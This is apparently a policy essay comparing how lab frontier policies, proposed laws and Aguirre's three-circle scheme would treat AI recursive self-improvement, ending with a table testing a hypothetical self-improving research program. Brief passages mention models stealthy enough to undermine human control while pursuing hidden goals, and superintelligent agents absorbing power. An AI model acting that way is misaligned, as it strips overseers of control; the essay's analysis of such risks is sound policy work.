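None of these thresholds requires a model to change itself or to have a goal of its own. A chatbot that only answered researchers' questions could cross Anthropic's threshold if its answers were good enough. A model competent only in machine learning could cross any of the thresholds. The policies measure the effect on the company's research, so they fit Drexler's picture of a laboratory that improves recursively while each program in it stays the same.

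Google DeepMind deals with goals separately, through its thresholds for "instrumental reasoning." These concern whether a model understands its situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, to seriously undermine human control. A model that meets them could pursue a hidden goal but doesn't necessarily have one.

Suppose again that AI does a share s of the research instantly and the rest takes as long as before. Research then becomes 1/(1 − s) times as fast, so AI would have to do 50% of the research to meet the twofold speed threshold and 80% to meet OpenAI's fivefold threshold.

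In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had not met its yardstick. This fits its report that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research, because that share is well short of 50%, even if Claude finished all of it instantly. The finding predates two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

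The hardest part of applying Anthropic's yardstick is judging whether AI *caused* the doubling, because nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI. Suppose progress is running at 2.4 times its old pace. If new chips and new staff would have raised it to 1.5 times anyway, AI has contributed a factor of 1.6, and the company is below the line. If they would have raised it to only 1.1 times, AI's factor is about 2.2, and the company is over the line.

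A *sustained* doubling also takes time to confirm, so a company will already have had months of faster progress by the time it is sure. OpenAI's "superhuman research-scientist agent" criterion is meant to give an earlier warning, although people could argue for months about whether an agent is superhuman.

OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development at the Critical level until it has worked out adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach that level, for cybersecurity rather than self-improvement. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as writing that month that "fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today". OpenAI also wrote that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. The thresholds may change, since the company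 was rewriting the framework by August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### Waiting periods and perplexity

A threshold doesn't restrict a company until the company crosses it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also proposed a speed limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The limit is one of his five principles for a law and aims to prevent "full recursive self-improvement". The Japanese outlet Mynavi News explains that term as AI repeatedly improving its own code, design and training, and developing its successors, without human involvement.

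A company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable frontier model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait on itself. During those two weeks, it may still use the new model for safety and security research if it has judged the model safe to use internally.

The rule applies to what people do with a model, so nobody has to decide whether the model is an AGI or has goals. It also limits how fast models can help build their successors, however capable they become. If each new model had to help build the next, a 90-day wait would allow at most four generations a year and a 14-day wait at most 26, even if the research took no time.

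The words "much more capable" leave a gap, though. A company could improve its model by 5% at a time, and fifteen such steps would more than double its ability without any single step looking large. The regulator would need to measure the total improvement across all the steps.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that safety experts thought the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Casar repeated his call for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

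OpenAI's leaders published a different idea within hours of Amodei's. As the Greek outlet InfoCom describes it, companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They would judge ability partly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers being better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8.

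Perplexity tends to fall as models become more capable, but it doesn't measure generality, goals or self-improvement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures and that the measure doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. It also wouldn't capture any improvement an agent made to its own scaffold.

### What "AGI" decided between OpenAI and Microsoft

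For several years, a lot of money depended on the word "AGI". Microsoft invested in OpenAI from 2019 onwards and in return received a licence to only the technology OpenAI developed before AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, which its charter defined as outperforming people at most valuable work. Declaring AGI would have excluded OpenAI's best models from Microsoft's licence, so OpenAI had a reason to declare it early and Microsoft had a reason to object.

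In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could earn about $100 billion in profit. This test has little to do with generality, because a narrow program that was very good at trading shares might pass it, and a machine that could do every job but gave its work away would fail.

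Microsoft and OpenAI have since removed most of the contract terms that depended on AGI. An agreement in October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to confirm any declaration of AGI, and let Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's models, including those developed after AGI, until 2032. Some payments and research rights still depended on the panel's decision. A further agreement in April 2026 made OpenAI's payments run until 2030 regardless of its technical progress. So when people argued in September about whether GPT-6 Astra was an AGI, much less money was at stake than two years earlier.

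### Aguirre's three circles

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the law should consider how autonomy, generality and intelligence overlap. He reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence", which combines all three. A system with only one or two of these properties can be useful and fairly easy to control. He wants to keep companies from building systems that have all three.

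The chapter *Need-to-knows about AI neural networks* explains two of the circles, generality and autonomy. A general-purpose system performs a wide range of tasks, including many that nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones as it works. Autonomy ranges from passive tools that give people information to agents that act with little oversight. Goals can come from the training objective, the user or the system itself. Aguirre calls the claim that AI can't have its own goals "absolute nonsense".

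His rules become stricter as the circles overlap:

- *Strong in none:* no special requirements.
- *Strong in one:* rules that depend on how people use the system.
- *Strong in two:* registration before training, then a documented safety argument and independent audits before release.
- *Strong in all three:* approval before training, and something close to a guarantee of safety before release.

He would also prohibit any model that took more than 10^27 operations to train or runs at more than 10^20 operations a second, until countries agree to lift the cap. Developers of systems in the central area would be liable for harm even if they hadn't been careless.

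The scheme has a clear advantage over the Hawley-Blumenthal definition, under which a system with only two of the three characteristics is not a superintelligence. Under Aguirre's rules, the duties increase gradually, so a company has a reason to leave out a property it doesn't need. For example, a firm that wants a program to design proteins could avoid paperwork by making it narrow.

However, regulators would need to know when a system is "strong" in each property, and there is no agreed scale for any of them. Autonomy is the hardest to measure because it depends so much on the scaffold. A model could be passive when the regulator registers it and autonomous a week later, after a customer has written a loop that feeds its answers back to it. The compute caps don't depend on such judgements, but they become outdated as training methods improve. If training methods became twice as efficient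 every year, a model trained with 10^27 operations five years from now would be as good as one trained with 32 times as many today.

Another objection is that rivals wouldn't stop. Amodei thinks that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Aguirre argues in a later essay, *Control Inversion*, that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to whoever built them. If he is right, building them first would bring no advantage. But before agreeing to stop, a government would have to believe this about its rivals' machines as well as its own.

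Self-improvement isn't one of Aguirre's three properties either. He could reply that a self-improving system becomes dangerous only once it is also strong in all three, and that his rules would apply by then. That works if someone keeps checking whether the system has reached that point.

### A narrow program that improves itself

An imaginary program can illustrate what each rule covers. A firm of 30 people with $40 million in revenue owns a program that does only machine-learning research. The firm trained the program's model on code and research papers, using 10^24 operations. The program runs unattended and looks for ways to make its next version better at research. Every week it rewrites its scaffold and retrains its model with another 10^23 operations. It can't write a decent letter, and it runs only on the firm's computers. Since the firm switched it on, the firm's research has gone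 three times as fast.

| Rule | What it turns on | Does it catch the program? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, AI system | Some autonomy and any objective | Yes, but with almost no duties for in-house research |
| EU, general-purpose model | Generality | Probably not. It passes the rule of thumb on compute, but its range is narrow |
| EU, systemic risk | Generality and capability, usually judged by compute | No, because it isn't general-purpose |
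| Hawley-Blumenthal, superintelligence | Generality, goals and self-modification together | No, because it lacks generality |
| Hawley-Blumenthal, duties | Compute | No |
| Sanders-Casar ban | Generality, or the ability to disempower humanity | Not at first |
| California and New York | Generality, compute and revenue | No |
| Trump's order | Human-defined objectives | Yes, but with no duties |
| White House accord | Whether the company signed | No |
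| OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's policies | The effect on AI research | Yes, if one of them owned it and research there sped up as much |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a frontier model to build its successor | No, because it isn't near the frontier |
| Aguirre's proposal | Autonomy, generality and intelligence | Partly. It is strong in two, so the firm would have to register it |

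If one of the three big companies owned the program and that company's research tripled in speed, the three companies' policies would still classify the program differently. A sustained tripling is well over Anthropic's threshold and would probably count as "substantially faster" under Google DeepMind's policy. It would fall short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical threshold, although the program might qualify instead as a superhuman research-scientist agent. The firm with 30 employees wrote none of these policies and doesn't have to follow them.

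Retraining wouldn't soon bring the program under the compute rules either. Even if a regulator counted every weekly round towards a single model, the program would need 90 weeks to reach the European threshold of 10^25 and about 19 years to reach 10^26. It might have given itself modules for law and cookery long before then and so started to look like a general-purpose model, but no rule in the table would have required anyone to watch for the change.

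One can argue for leaving the program alone, because its model is far smaller than the largest ones and most self-improving programs so far have run into a limit. A law that applied to every system that modifies itself would also cover phone keyboards. A narrower rule could apply to programs that build their own successors without human approval, but it would still cover a student who repeats the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment on a laptop. Lawmakers could add the companies' test, so that the rule applied only if research was also speeding up. The firm's 30 people would then have to estimate how fast it would have progressed without the program, a difficult estimate that Anthropic also has to make.
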